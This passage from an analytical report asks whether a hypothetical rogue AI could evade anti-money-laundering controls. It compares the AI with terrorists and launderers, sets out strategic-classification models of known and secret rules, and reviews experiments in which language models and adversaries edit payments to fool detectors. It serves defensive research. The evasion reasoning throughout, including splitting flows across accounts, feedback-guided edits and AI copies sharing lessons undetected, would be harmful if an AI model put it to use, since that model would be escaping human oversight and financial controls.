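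The consequences of a failed trial depend on what the bank suspects. The refused cheque did the hijackers little harm, and they went on using their accounts. If a trial leads to an investigation, the person responsible can go to prison, and their associates may too. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, investigators traced one telephone card to the man who had supplied it, then used the other cards to find more of the group. The bombers had planned further attacks, and the investigation ended their chance to use what they had learned.

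People can avoid some of these problems by copying someone who has already succeeded, as the former detective Tristram Hicks thinks criminals generally do. But this is risky because the experienced launderer may be a police officer. Chris Mathers told Cochrane that undercover officers pretending to launder money did "the same thing as the criminals" while they gathered evidence. John Cassara added that criminals know the police keep using the same undercover methods, but the operations have still been fairly successful. Knowing that some launderers are undercover officers does not help criminals much in identifying them.

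### Human groups and a rogue AI compared

In the table, "documented" means that the claim is based on research, investigations or testimony about real people. All the entries for a rogue AI are inferred, because there seems to be no public record of an AI system learning by trial how real banks respond.

| | Human groups | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Manuals exist, but many people copy experienced associates instead (documented) | Most common published red flags, from memory or by searching (inferred) |
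| Practical knowledge | Comes from living and working in a place, and transfers poorly to other places (documented) | Many written accounts of banking, but little experience as a customer of a particular bank (inferred) |
| Feedback | Refusals, questions and closures, with internal alerts hidden (documented) | The same, unless it obtains inside information (inferred) |
| Cost of failure | Prison or death, which often ends the learning (documented) | Lost money and accounts, arrest of human helpers, discovery and shutdown (inferred) |
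| Parallel attempts | Some launderers use dozens of accounts, which is slower and more costly (documented) | Many copies could try at once if each had an account (inferred) |
| Sharing of lessons | Traffickers keep lessons in routines, while secrecy between cells hinders militants (documented) | Copies could exchange complete records quickly if they could communicate undetected (inferred) |

The AI probably does have an advantage in written knowledge, but the last two rows could matter more. A person who tries something learns from one case and may tell a few friends. A group of AI copies could pool every result, and none would have to fear prison. In the calculation above, with v at 10%, ten silent trials on separate accounts would lower the estimate from 30% to about 15%, while one lowered it only to 28%.

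That figure assumes the bank treats the behaviour the same way each time and that any visible signs of trouble appear independently. Neither assumption is likely to hold fully. If the accounts resemble one another, one investigation could expose several of them, and police might ask the bank to leave them all open. The ten trials also create ten sets of records. Copies of one model would probably be wrong about what banks look for in the same ways, so they might all make the same error at once. Human criminals are more varied, and some may do well simply because they happened to behave differently.

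The AI might also lack some human weaknesses. Kenney describes "burn syndrome", the fear among people on covert missions that everyone around them knows what they are doing. It makes them behave awkwardly and attract the attention they are trying to avoid. Ahmed Ressam, on his way to attack Los Angeles airport in 1999, acted so nervously at a border inspection that officers searched him, and he then tried to run. An AI making a payment online would not have this problem, but a person it persuaded to visit a bank would.

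### Does ignorance get terrorists caught?

The evidence gives only limited support to the idea that terrorists get caught mainly because they don't know what looks suspicious.

Moussaoui is one of the better examples in its favour. He paid almost $9,000 in cash for flight training and could not account for the money when questioned, which is close to a textbook red flag. However, his flight instructor called the FBI, and the money was only one of several odd things about him. He also wanted advanced training on large airliners without being a working pilot, and showed no interest in taking off or landing. If he had studied banking red flags carefully, he would have removed one of these clues.

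Many of the other mistakes Kenney collects have nothing to do with banks. A man involved in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing returned to the rental agency to claim a refund on the van he and his associates had blown up. Three of the 9/11 plotters got into trouble with traffic police or immigration officers. The Madrid bombers traded hashish for their explosives, so there was no payment for a bank to notice, and investigators identified them through their telephones.

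The 9/11 Commission published a detailed account of the hijackers' errors, and anyone could read it online. Yet Kenney found that later militants do not appear to have learned much from their predecessors' mistakes, and that most plots after 9/11 were even more careless. He attributes this carelessness to several causes, including a shortage of relevant practice, combat experience that did not transfer to Western cities, and a belief that God had already settled the outcome. Reading more would not have solved these problems. An AI that consistently applied what it had read might do better, but much of that advantage would come from diligence, and it is unclear how consistent a system would be over months of dealing with banks.

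The cases are also biased, because researchers know much more about people who were caught or who carried out an attack than about those who quietly sent money and stopped. Kenney included successful attacks because the press reports so much about bungled ones, but he could not include plots that nobody discovered. The share of terrorists who make obvious mistakes may therefore be smaller than it appears.

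The 9/11 case is a more direct problem for the claim, because the hijackers knew little about banking and no bank reported them. If an uninformed customer making small, ordinary payments has a 1% chance of being reported, knowing every red flag can lower that chance by one percentage point at most. The hijackers put about $300,000 through American accounts in nearly two years. Per year, that is more than five times the $27,000 that Bollinger and colleagues estimated computing costs for one highly active AI agent. One plot cannot establish a detection rate, and banks have improved their monitoring since 2001, but FATF's 2025 report suggests that small sums from lawful sources are still hard to notice.

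Extra knowledge would have helped the authorities far more than the hijackers. The US government had reason to believe that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were al-Qaeda operatives in the country. Their transactions were ordinary, but both men had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until 10 September. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that the government could have found the two men if it had learned of these accounts in August 2001.

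The 9/11 Commission's staff considered bank reporting reasonably effective against money laundering, provided that banks carry it out properly, because drug traffickers and similar criminals have to move sums large enough to stand out. Most launderers understand this, so they use other routes or divide the money among many accounts, which is slower and costs more. A thousand AI copies that needed $27 million a year would be in much the same position. Knowing the rules would be more useful to them than to a single copy, but acting on that knowledge would also take them more time and money.

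## What happens to a fixed rule when the adversary knows it

The time and money an adversary needs to avoid a known rule depend on what the adversary has to change. Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a defender, who sorts people into two groups, and an adversary, who wants to end up in the better group. Much later work builds on this model.

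### Cheap signs and costly signs

The defender moves first and commits to a rule. The adversary sees the rule and can then change its *features*, meaning whatever the rule measures. Let c(x, y) be the cost of changing from features x to features y, and let g be the gain from passing. An adversary that would fail as it is looks for the cheapest features that pass, and adopts them if:

c(x, y) < g

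The adversary changes nothing if even the smallest adaptation cost, c(x, y), is too high. The defender knows these costs and tries to choose the rule that will classify people most accurately after they have responded to it. For a bank, passing means raising no alert. Letting a launderer pass counts as an error even if the account now looks ordinary.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that wants to admit promising pupils. The number of books in a household predicts success at school quite well, but if the school used it for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of books nobody reads. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Spam is different because removing a link to malicious software might get a message past a filter, but would also leave it of little use to the spammer.

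Red flags also differ in how hard they are to fake. An account holder can usually change the timing of payments easily, but reducing the total is harder because the purpose of the account is to move the money. Red flags come largely from the cases of people who got caught, so even a sign with an excellent record could be a poor basis for a rule that the adversary knows, and one with a weaker record could work better if it is hard to fake.

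Hardt and colleagues prove that the defender needs only a single cut-off on price when each set of features has its own price and changing from one set to another costs the difference. The rule passes everyone whose features are priced at or above the cut-off. An adversary aims only for the cheapest features that pass, so the other details of the rule make no difference to it. The defender should set the cut-off higher than it would for people who do not respond to the rule, to allow for what adversaries are willing to spend.

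Raising the cut-off burdens honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which people have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 deserve to pass. Raising a score costs one-third per point, and passing is worth 1. With the cut-off at 50, people at 48 and 49 would gain by faking the missing points. With the cut-off at 52, nobody below 50 would gain, since even a person at 49 would have to pay 1 to get 1. The rule now sorts everyone correctly, but people at 50 and 51 have to pay for points they should not need.

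Hardt and colleagues show that with more complicated costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally optimal rule is hard, under a standard assumption about computation. These results concern the worst case, and a bank may still find a good rule for the costs it faces.

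A bigger practical problem is that the bank has to estimate how hard it is for launderers to adapt to the rule. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it did better than a standard classifier even when they got this estimate considerably wrong and there was only a little gaming. That is encouraging, but adapting could be much easier or harder for a rogue AI than for a person, and nobody seems to have measured the difference. If an AI could easily do what takes a person weeks, a rule designed around human launderers would be too lenient.

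### How a known rule limits volume

Suppose a bank flags every account that moves more than 50 units of money in a month (the numbers here are invented), and the adversary knows the exact rule. To move 1,000 units a month without being flagged, the adversary needs at least 20 accounts.

The rule will not flag any of those accounts, but the bank has other controls, such as referrals by staff and inquiries from the police. Let q be the chance that these controls find a given account during the month. If they find each account independently of the others, the chance that all k accounts survive is:

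P(all survive) = (1 − q)^k

| Amount needed per month | Limit per account | Accounts | All survive if q = 3% | All survive if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 54% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 40 | 30% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 94% | 81% |

Once the adversary knows the rule, it works mainly as a limit on how much each account can move. This is a serious obstacle for someone who needs to move 1,000 units, because they need many accounts and each one gives the other controls another chance to find something. Someone who needs to move only 50 units can stay under the limit with one account. A single AI agent that only has to pay for its own computing is more like the person moving 50 units, while a thousand copies of it are more like the person moving 1,000.

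The bank could halve the limit to 25 units, and the adversary would then need 40 accounts instead of 20. But if 1,000 honest customers move more than 50 units in a month and 4,000 move more than 25, false alerts would quadruple, leaving analysts less time for everything else. If this halved the chance that the other controls find an account, from 3% to 1.5%, all 40 accounts would survive with probability 55%. The probability was 54% under the original limit, so the bank would have gained nothing from the stricter rule.

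The adversary's risk of losing accounts also grows over time. At q = 3%, a single account has about a 69% chance of lasting a year, but the chance that all 20 do is less than 0.1%. The adversary may not need them all to survive, though. If it can replace accounts as it loses them, it needs an average of 0.6 new accounts a month to keep 20 at q = 3%, or two a month at q = 10%. How difficult that is depends on how hard accounts are to get.

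### When one account leads to another

The calculation so far assumes that finding one account does not help the bank find the others. That assumption is unlikely to hold when a single adversary controls them all, because the accounts serve the same purpose and an investigator may be able to trace the connection.

In the worst case for the adversary, finding any one of the 20 accounts exposes the rest. At q = 3%, there is still a 54% chance that none is found that month. In the other 46% of cases, the adversary loses all 20 instead of the usual one or two. The average loss rises from 0.6 accounts a month to about nine, and at q = 10% it rises from two to almost 18.

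But a connection between the accounts can also help the adversary. Suppose the accounts are so alike that the controls detect either all of them or none, with a 3% chance of detection each month. All 20 then survive the month with probability 97%, the same as for a single account. The average loss is still 0.6 accounts a month, but the adversary occasionally loses all 20 at once instead of regularly losing a few. Real accounts would probably be connected in both ways, since controls that miss one may miss similar ones for the same reason, and an investigator who finds one can look for the rest.

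The adversary also has to guess q, and the same guess applies to every account. If it thinks 3% and 10% are equally likely, its chance of keeping all 20 accounts is the average of 54% and 12%, or about 33%. (Using the average q of 6.5% would give 26%, which is wrong because the bank's controls are either good or poor against all the accounts together.) The adversary would learn a good deal about the rule from reading every published red flag, but very little about q. For an adversary with large needs, q may matter more than the rule.

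### A simulated adversary that learns from frozen accounts

In this example, the adversary knows the rule from the start. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, simulate an adversary that has to work out the rule. Their artificial data, from IBM, covers 1.4 million transactions in seven markets over ten days. They train a machine-learning model on the first eight days to give each transaction a risk score, and let the adversary adapt in the last two.

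The simulated adversary sees which accounts the regulator has frozen and infers the threshold from the lowest score among them. It can then make its transfers smaller or less frequent, but either change carries a penalty that rises with the square of the change. It reacts only to the threshold and does not attack the model that produces the scores.

Ni and colleagues compare a fixed threshold with a mechanism they call *temporal value assignment*. It credits banks for early and accurate warnings, and the regulator bases its decisions on risk scores accumulated over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how long old scores count. In their proofs, the latest period has a weight of 1 − γ, or 10% when γ = 0.9. Earlier behaviour therefore still counts against an adversary that suddenly starts behaving well.

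*Average precision* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a detector ranks rare illicit cases above legitimate ones. Averaged over the two test days, adaptation reduced this score in relative terms by 13.7% under the fixed threshold, 3.9% under the mechanism at γ = 0.5, and 1.2% under the mechanism at γ = 0.9. On the first test day, for example, the score was 0.474 without adaptation, 0.413 with adaptation against the fixed threshold, and 0.468 with adaptation against the mechanism at γ = 0.9.

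So the fixed threshold lost some performance, but far from all of it. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary bank rules, because the threshold was a cut-off on a machine-learning score, not on something like the number of senders. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (Zheng, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, reports a larger gap, with fixed rules preventing 49.41% of potential losses and an adaptive policy preventing 79.25%. But that comparison is about deciding when to intervene, and does not isolate the effect of an adversary who learns the rule.

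The small fall at γ = 0.9 seems to be partly because the adversary adapted very little. Its adaptation cost, in the simulation's units, was 1.81 against the fixed threshold and only 0.05 against the mechanism. Ni and colleagues interpret this as deterrence, since adapting cost more than it was worth. An adversary with lower costs than they assumed would adapt more. The simulated adversary also had only two ways to adapt, and it could not abandon an account and open a new one, as launderers can in the theoretical model. A new account has no history, so switching accounts would be an obvious way to weaken a mechanism that relies on history, and the 1.2% figure may be too optimistic.

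#### The delay before the adversary responds

The theory also assumes that the adversary takes at least one period to respond to an intervention. Ni and colleagues estimate this delay at 2.8 periods, but they fitted it to artificial data, so it is not evidence of how quickly real launderers respond. The adaptation test covered only two periods, which is shorter than the estimated delay and much too short to show what happens over months of repeated adaptation.

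The assumption of a delay is partly wrong for an informed adversary. An adversary that learns from frozen accounts must wait for the regulator to freeze some, but an AI that already knows the published red flags can act on them before its first payment. It would still need feedback to learn the details of a particular system. The simulation arguably gives the adversary too much of this feedback, because it shows which accounts the regulator froze. Real customers rarely get such informative feedback, so the actual delay could be long even for an AI that processes new information at once.

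Ni and colleagues also prove a bound on the defender's *regret*. This is the defender's total loss from missed cases and false alarms over T periods, minus the loss it would have had with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If |A| is the number of strategies available to the adversary, then apart from a constant factor, regret under the mechanism is at most:

√(T · |A| · log|A|) + δT(1 − γ)²

The first term grows more slowly than T, so its contribution per period shrinks towards zero. The second term grows in proportion to T, although a higher γ makes it much smaller. With δ = 2.8, it falls from 0.7T at γ = 0.5 to 0.028T at γ = 0.9. Ni and colleagues conclude that regret is sublinear (grows more slowly than T) when γ is close to 1, but their bound does not show this for any fixed γ below 1. To guarantee sublinear regret, the defender would have to keep moving γ closer to 1 as T increases.

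The linear bound on the mechanism's regret is only an upper limit, so the actual regret may grow more slowly. For fixed thresholds, the paper argues that regret grows at least linearly. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect a smaller loss per period under the mechanism than under fixed thresholds, but it doesn't guarantee that the defender eventually catches up.

Oddly, the bound also gets worse as the delay δ gets longer, which would mean that a slower adversary is more dangerous. This looks like a mistake in the proof, which sums T/δ rounds of adaptation that each contribute δ(1 − γ)². The total should be T(1 − γ)². Correcting the sum would remove the dependence on δ but leave the linear growth in T.

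Regret is also a limited measure because it compares the defender with the best fixed policy on the transactions that actually took place, although the adversary would have behaved differently under another policy. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that sublinear regret against an adaptive adversary is generally impossible under a stronger comparison that accounts for this.

### Keeping the rule secret

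Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution" to adversaries exploiting a rule, because information can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its results. Inferring it is harder in banking than in most of the cases they consider, since customers rarely learn whether they triggered an alert.

The invented example suggests that keeping the limit secret helps much more against large flows than against small ones. Suppose the adversary knows that the bank limits each account's monthly volume but not where the limit is. If it needs to move 1,000 units a month and assumes a limit of 100, it will use ten accounts, and all of them will be caught because the real limit is 50. If it cautiously assumes 25, it needs 40 accounts instead of 20, and at q = 3% its chance of keeping them all falls from 54% to 30%. For an adversary that needs to move only 50 units, the same caution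 means using two accounts instead of one, and the chance falls only from 97% to 94%.

An adversary that discovers one bank's settings may learn little about another's. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, the best threshold for intervening ranged from 0.316 to 0.523 across seven markets.

Keeping the rule secret can also hurt the defender. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the *price of opacity* as the defender's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. They measured it on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform. The simulated lender used the method of Hardt and colleagues, and each applicant tried to infer the lender's rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still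 raised it by about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 results.

This happened because the lender had raised its cut-off, expecting good applicants to know how to reach it. Applicants who had to guess often changed the wrong things or changed too little. When samples were small, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule.

This result probably does not carry over to banks' monitoring. Everyone who applies for a loan wants approval, so honest applicants adapt to the rule as well as dishonest ones. Most honest bank customers probably do not arrange their payments around monitoring rules. Ghalme and colleagues also prove that when secrecy changes someone's result, it always changes it from a pass to a fail. If only adversaries adapt, everyone whose result changes is someone the bank wants to flag, so hiding a given rule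 can only reduce its errors. Ghalme and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about banks, but they find artificial cases in which secrecy helped the defender.

Some honest customers would still be harmed by guessing the rule wrongly. In a simulation using the Prosper data, one applicant inferred the wrong rule because nearly all her contacts on the platform had been refused. She changed her details and was refused, though her original application would have been approved. A bank customer who acts on rumours about what banks dislike could similarly create a pattern that raises an alert, and the bank might not be allowed to explain what went wrong.

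Zheng and colleagues point out that investigators have to trace why a system flagged a customer, and that regulators require banks to explain the logic of automated decisions. A bank can explain a rule to analysts and examiners while keeping it from customers, although a rule simple enough to explain easily is also easy to leak.

A defender can also reveal only part of its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the defender announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and people respond according to their prior beliefs about which is in use. Choosing the best set to announce is NP-hard if those beliefs can take any form. A published list of red flags is a little like such a set, since a bank's rules probably resemble some of the entries. But FATF and national regulators did not design their lists to mislead evaders, and there is no reason to think the lists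 are the best ones for doing so.

### Choosing at random

Leaks do less damage to a partly random rule, because even an adversary that has read the bank's settings cannot predict the next draw. Braverman and Garg show that randomness can also remove the incentive to adapt. In their example with scores from 1 to 100, the defender could pass nobody up to 48, one-third of people at 49, two-thirds at 50, and everyone from 51. Each extra point takes one-third of a unit of effort and raises the chance of passing by at most one-third, so nobody gains by faking. With one person at each score, the expected number of errors is two-thirds. The fixed cut-off at 52 made no errors but led honest people to waste one unit of effort in total, so the random rule is slightly better overall if an error counts as much as a unit of effort.

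A bank could similarly draw a new volume limit for each account every month, with all values between 25 and 75 equally likely. To be sure of avoiding every alert, an adversary would have to keep each account at 25 units or less, so it would need 40 accounts, as it would with a fixed limit of 25. With 39 accounts, each would have to carry slightly more than 25 units, and at q = 3% the chance that nothing goes wrong would fall from 30% to about 18%. An honest customer who moves 40 units a month would be flagged in 30% of months, compared with every month under a fixed limit of 25. But a careless launderer who moves 60 units a month through one account would escape the rule in 30% of months, whereas a fixed limit of 50 would always flag the account.

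The random rule is hard to stick to. Once informed adversaries keep below 25 units, many of the alerts between 25 and 75 will be about honest customers, and the bank will be tempted to stop reviewing them. If it does, the adversaries can move more through each account. Braverman and Garg prove more generally that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the defender could do even better by breaking its promise after people have responded. A bank as intent as TD Bank was on keeping compliance costs flat would probably break its promise. An examiner could check that a bank keeps drawing its limits at random as promised, though this would add to the examiner's work.

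Randomness may also be legally unacceptable. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical applicants to receive identical results. This is a strong objection to refusing loans or closing accounts at random, but a weaker one to random alerts, which only lead to a review. People already accept random checks at customs and in tax audits. But an alert raised partly by chance gives the analyst less reason to suspect the customer, and analysts already get many false alerts. Zheng and colleagues say the false-positive rates of rule-based systems often exceed 95%.

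Because promises to randomise are hard to keep, Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier, for example by restricting the information the defender receives. In some of their examples, a fixed rule based on noisy features is more accurate than any fixed rule based on exact ones, because faking a small improvement no longer reliably benefits the person who does it. All their results are for a single feature. A bank seems unlikely to use this idea for much of its monitoring, since its analysts need exact records to investigate alerts.

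## Experiments with adaptive launderers and detection models

An adversary facing a machine-learning detector has no rule to read, but it can use general knowledge of what looks suspicious, or watch how the detector responds and adjust. A few recent experiments help compare the two approaches, though most use artificial data.

### Edits with and without detector feedback

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, provide the most direct comparison. They worried that artificial data for testing detectors usually contains laundering built from a few fixed templates, so a detector can score well just by learning the templates. They tested five *graph neural networks*, which judge each payment together with the payments around it. All five had an average precision of at least 0.97 on an older template-based dataset, but between 0.27 and 0.35 on a new dataset without templates.

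The two datasets differ in other ways too, so Chen and colleagues also ran a controlled test on AMLWorld, an artificial dataset from IBM. They kept the underlying payment network fixed and had a language model edit groups of illicit payments. The edits could change the accounts, amounts and times, but the payments still had to be possible. In one version, the language model got no feedback from a detector. In another, a detector scored the payments before and after each edit, and the researchers trained the language model towards edits that lowered the score.

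They measured the effect on one graph network and on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and here classified each payment using only that payment's details. The table also gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged payments that are illicit with the share of illicit payments that the detector flags.

| Illicit payments | Graph network, average precision | Graph network, F1 | XGBoost, average precision | XGBoost, F1 |
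|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.376 | 0.405 |
| Edited without feedback | 0.538 | 0.574 | 0.401 | 0.457 |
| Edited with feedback | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.328 | 0.385 |
| Edited with feedback from a tree-based detector | 0.430 | 0.481 | Not reported | Not reported |

Edits made without feedback lowered the graph network's average precision by 0.100, and edits made with feedback lowered it by 0.126. But the edits without feedback made XGBoost slightly better at finding the illicit payments, while the edits with feedback made it worse.

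This suggests that general knowledge can help an evader, but not reliably. The same changes hid the payments from one detector and exposed them to another, and a language model without feedback could not tell which would happen. An evader that doesn't know what kind of detector a bank uses could make itself easier to find by trying to look ordinary.

Feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because the training also penalised edits that the program could not carry out, which may have made the model a more competent editor. The version without feedback is only a rough stand-in for an AI that has read the red flags, because the language model edited laundering schemes already in the data rather than planning its own.

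The feedback was also much better than any bank customer could get, since real customers mostly get none. The score combined F1, average precision and a third performance measure, none of which can be calculated without knowing which payments are illicit.

### Practising on one detector to evade another

An adversary that cannot query a bank's detector might practise on a different one. Chen and colleagues found that this worked. Edits guided by feedback from a tree-based detector lowered the graph network's average precision to 0.430, a larger drop than in the main feedback version. They describe this as a check that the edits were not merely tailored to a graph network, which implies that a graph network had guided the main version.

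It would be odd if practising on the wrong kind of detector generally worked better than practising on the right kind. The difference may be partly chance, since each result is one number with no indication of how much it varies between runs.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks were weaker when the substitute model the attacker practised on differed from the real one. The experiment used real client records from three financial institutions. Its models predicted a client's age group and whether the client would leave or default on a loan. After practising, the attacker added a few payments to the end of a client's history to change the real model's prediction.

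When the attacker's substitute model was the same kind as the institution's model, the strongest attack changed the default prediction for 56% of clients by adding six payments to histories that averaged 268. When the models were of different kinds, the strongest attack changed it for 36%. Practising on a substitute therefore remained fairly effective even when the models differed. However, the attacker had trained the substitute on 35% of the institution's own dataset, and an outsider would rarely have labelled records from the bank it wanted to deceive.

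### Whether the detectors had seen the new behaviour

Chen and colleagues do not directly state whether they retrained the detectors on the edited payments, which affects how to interpret the results in *TransXion*. They generally train a detector on the earliest 60% of a dataset, validate it on the next 20% and test it on the last 20%. They probably did the same here, in which case each detector had learned from correctly labelled examples of the edited laundering before it was tested.

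In that case, the figures apply to a bank that has had time to retrain its detector, and a detector trained only on the original laundering might have done worse. Retraining could also explain why XGBoost improved. One language model made all the edits, so they may have shared features that XGBoost learned to recognise. A bank might detect many copies of one AI in the same way, but only after it had found and correctly labelled enough of their payments.

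Östman and colleagues tested detectors on laundering patterns absent from their training data. The simulated launderers used three patterns for eight weeks and then switched to others. The researchers trained the detectors on the first eight weeks and tested them on periods that reached further and further into the second eight. Performance fell, partly recovered, and fell again. It recovered because the early parts of the new patterns resembled the old ones.

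An adversary that changes its methods may therefore still do things that a detector recognises from older cases. However, these launderers changed methods on a schedule, regardless of what the detectors did. A launderer trying to evade the detectors might have avoided the behaviour they recognised.

### Learning only from acceptance and refusal

Real-world feedback is usually much cruder than a performance score. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a card fraudster who learns only whether each payment goes through. The program starts with no data about other customers and adjusts its payments as it goes. The paper compares it with an imitator that gets no feedback but has a sample of payments to copy.

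The table shows the share of fraudulent payments that succeeded, averaged from the first attempt onward. A *random forest* is another method that combines many decision trees. "History" means what the detector knows about earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal.

| Detector and data | What the attacker controls | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitator, no feedback |
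|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, artificial data | Everything the detector uses | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest, artificial data | Everything except history | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, artificial data | Everything the detector uses | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network, artificial data | Everything except history | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Random forest, real card data | Everything the detector uses | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
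| Random forest, real card data | About a quarter of what it uses | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |

Imitating ordinary payments worked at least as well as learning from 4,000 attempts when the attacker controlled everything the detector used. Imitation did much worse when the detector also used information the attacker could neither see nor change. In that case, learning from attempts made a large difference against the neural network, but hardly any against the random forest on artificial data.

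In ordinary tests on the artificial data, these two detectors had performed almost equally well, with the random forest finding 82% of the frauds and the neural network 81%. A bank that chooses a detector by its performance on past cases may therefore learn little about how well it would withstand an adversary that adapts.

Learning also involved many failures. At a success rate of 15%, the first 300 attempts include 255 refusals, and in this model the detector blocks the card as well as the payment. A launderer who lost an account with each refusal would need more than 250 accounts to get through this stage. Later gains could make up for these losses, since the averages in the first row imply a success rate of about 88% between attempts 1,001 and 4,000.

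This kind of learning is harder in laundering because a bank usually lets a suspicious payment through and reviews it afterwards. The launderer would count the payment as a success and might repeat behaviour that the bank had already reported. A program that learned from such misleading results could come to favour a method that was failing.

The real card data also has limitations. The payments are from September 2013, and the publisher transformed the records in a way that obscured what most columns meant. Lunghi and colleagues therefore chose at random which columns the attacker could control. They also balanced the data so that half of the payments were fraudulent, whereas fraud and laundering are rare in practice.

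### An attacker that knows the whole model

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that knows the detector's design and all its weights, the full payment network, and which payments are illicit. No outsider would know this much about a bank, so the experiment tests the worst case.

In their restricted test, the attacker can only redirect its own illicit payments, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. It cannot add payments or change their amounts or times. The researchers used two versions of IBM's artificial data, in which 0.102% and 0.051% of payments are illicit, and let the attacker redirect up to half of the illicit payments. They compared its choices with random redirection under the same limits.

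| Test | Fall in average precision, informed attacker | Fall, random redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, main graph network, both versions | Up to one fifth | Much smaller |
| Restricted, second graph network, more illicit payments | About 3% | 2% |
| Restricted, second graph network, fewer illicit payments | About 24% | 4% |
| Unrestricted, 10% of all payments redirected, four datasets | 39% to 70% | 19% to 64% |

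The difference between the two columns shows how much an attacker with the same powers gains from complete knowledge of the detector. In the restricted tests, the gain ranges from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. Small changes had little effect even with complete knowledge. On the main network, redirecting up to 5% of the illicit payments lowered average precision by less than 5%.

These results depend heavily on the attacker's powers. In the unrestricted test, the attacker could redirect anybody's payments, including lawful ones, to almost any account. In the smaller dataset with more crime, ten per cent of all payments in the test period is more than 80,000, although only 1,611 payments in that period were illicit. Even random redirection did a great deal of damage under these conditions. Heijmans and colleagues consider this attack implausible and use it mainly to justify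 the restricted one.

Even the restricted attacker could choose among 6,357 accounts in that dataset, because the researchers included every account that sent or received an illicit payment at any time, even if its first one came during the test period. This treats the launderers in the data as if they were all cooperating. A single gang or AI would have far fewer accounts, so redirecting payments would probably help it less. But a real launderer could also change the amounts and times of payments, which this attacker could not.

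Average precision measures how well the detector ranks all the illicit payments together, so a fall in the score does not translate directly into a launderer's chance of escape. If it falls by a fifth, some launderers may become much harder to find while others remain as exposed as before.

### Training detectors on attacked examples

Banks can respond with *adversarial training*: they attack their own detector, then train it on the altered examples with the correct labels. Heijmans and colleagues did this with attacks on 20% of the illicit payments. When the attacker then redirected half of the illicit payments, the detector's average precision fell only about as much as it had under random redirection before adversarial training. The training changed performance without an attack by at most 1.3 percentage points.

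On the dataset with more crime, a detector trained against attacks on 10% of the illicit payments lost more performance than one trained against attacks on 20%, at every level of attack.

In a separate test on a small artificial network, the detector had to recognise 11 payment patterns, some of which resemble laundering. Its average score was about 0.99 without an attack. The table gives the score when the attacker redirected 10% of all payments. In the middle column, the attacker also had to keep two general statistics of the network nearly unchanged, so that a simple check of them would not reveal the attack.

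| Share of payments attacked in training | Average precision, attacker must preserve statistics | Average precision, no such requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.795 |
| 0.5% | 0.876 | 0.881 |
| 1% | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| 2% | 0.882 | 0.887 |
| 5% | 0.879 | 0.889 |
| 10% | 0.878 | 0.887 |

Here even a little adversarial training recovered roughly 40% of the loss caused by the attack, and more training added almost nothing. The two entries in the first row show that preserving the statistics reduced the attack's damage by less than one percentage point, so a bank that relied on checking those statistics would have gained little.

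Adversarial training does not depend on keeping the detector secret, since the attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the retrained detector too. A bank can also run thousands of practice attacks on its own records without losing an account or alerting anybody, while an outsider has to learn from real payments. If an AI makes attacks easier to design, banks could use the same capability to produce training examples.

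However, when Heijmans and colleagues trained detectors against the unrestricted attack, the detectors' performance without an attack fell by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the trained detector also did worse than the original against attacks on up to 2% of payments. Training against implausibly strong adversaries could therefore cause a bank to miss more of the ordinary ones.

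Training a detector against one kind of attack may also leave it vulnerable to others. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only against redirected payments may remain vulnerable to changes in amounts or times. In experiments by Fursov and colleagues, about 15,000 altered examples were enough to protect a model against most attacks, but an attack that imitated ordinary sequences of payments still worked to some extent.

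Fursov and colleagues trained a separate model to recognise altered payment histories. It was right at least 97% of the time when the attacker had added payments to the end of a history. When the attacker had replaced earlier payments with realistic ones, its accuracy was only 42% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A bank customer can add payments but cannot rewrite old ones, so the first result is more relevant to laundering. But the model had trained on examples of the same attacks, and a bank may not have examples of a new one.

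### How much customer profiles help

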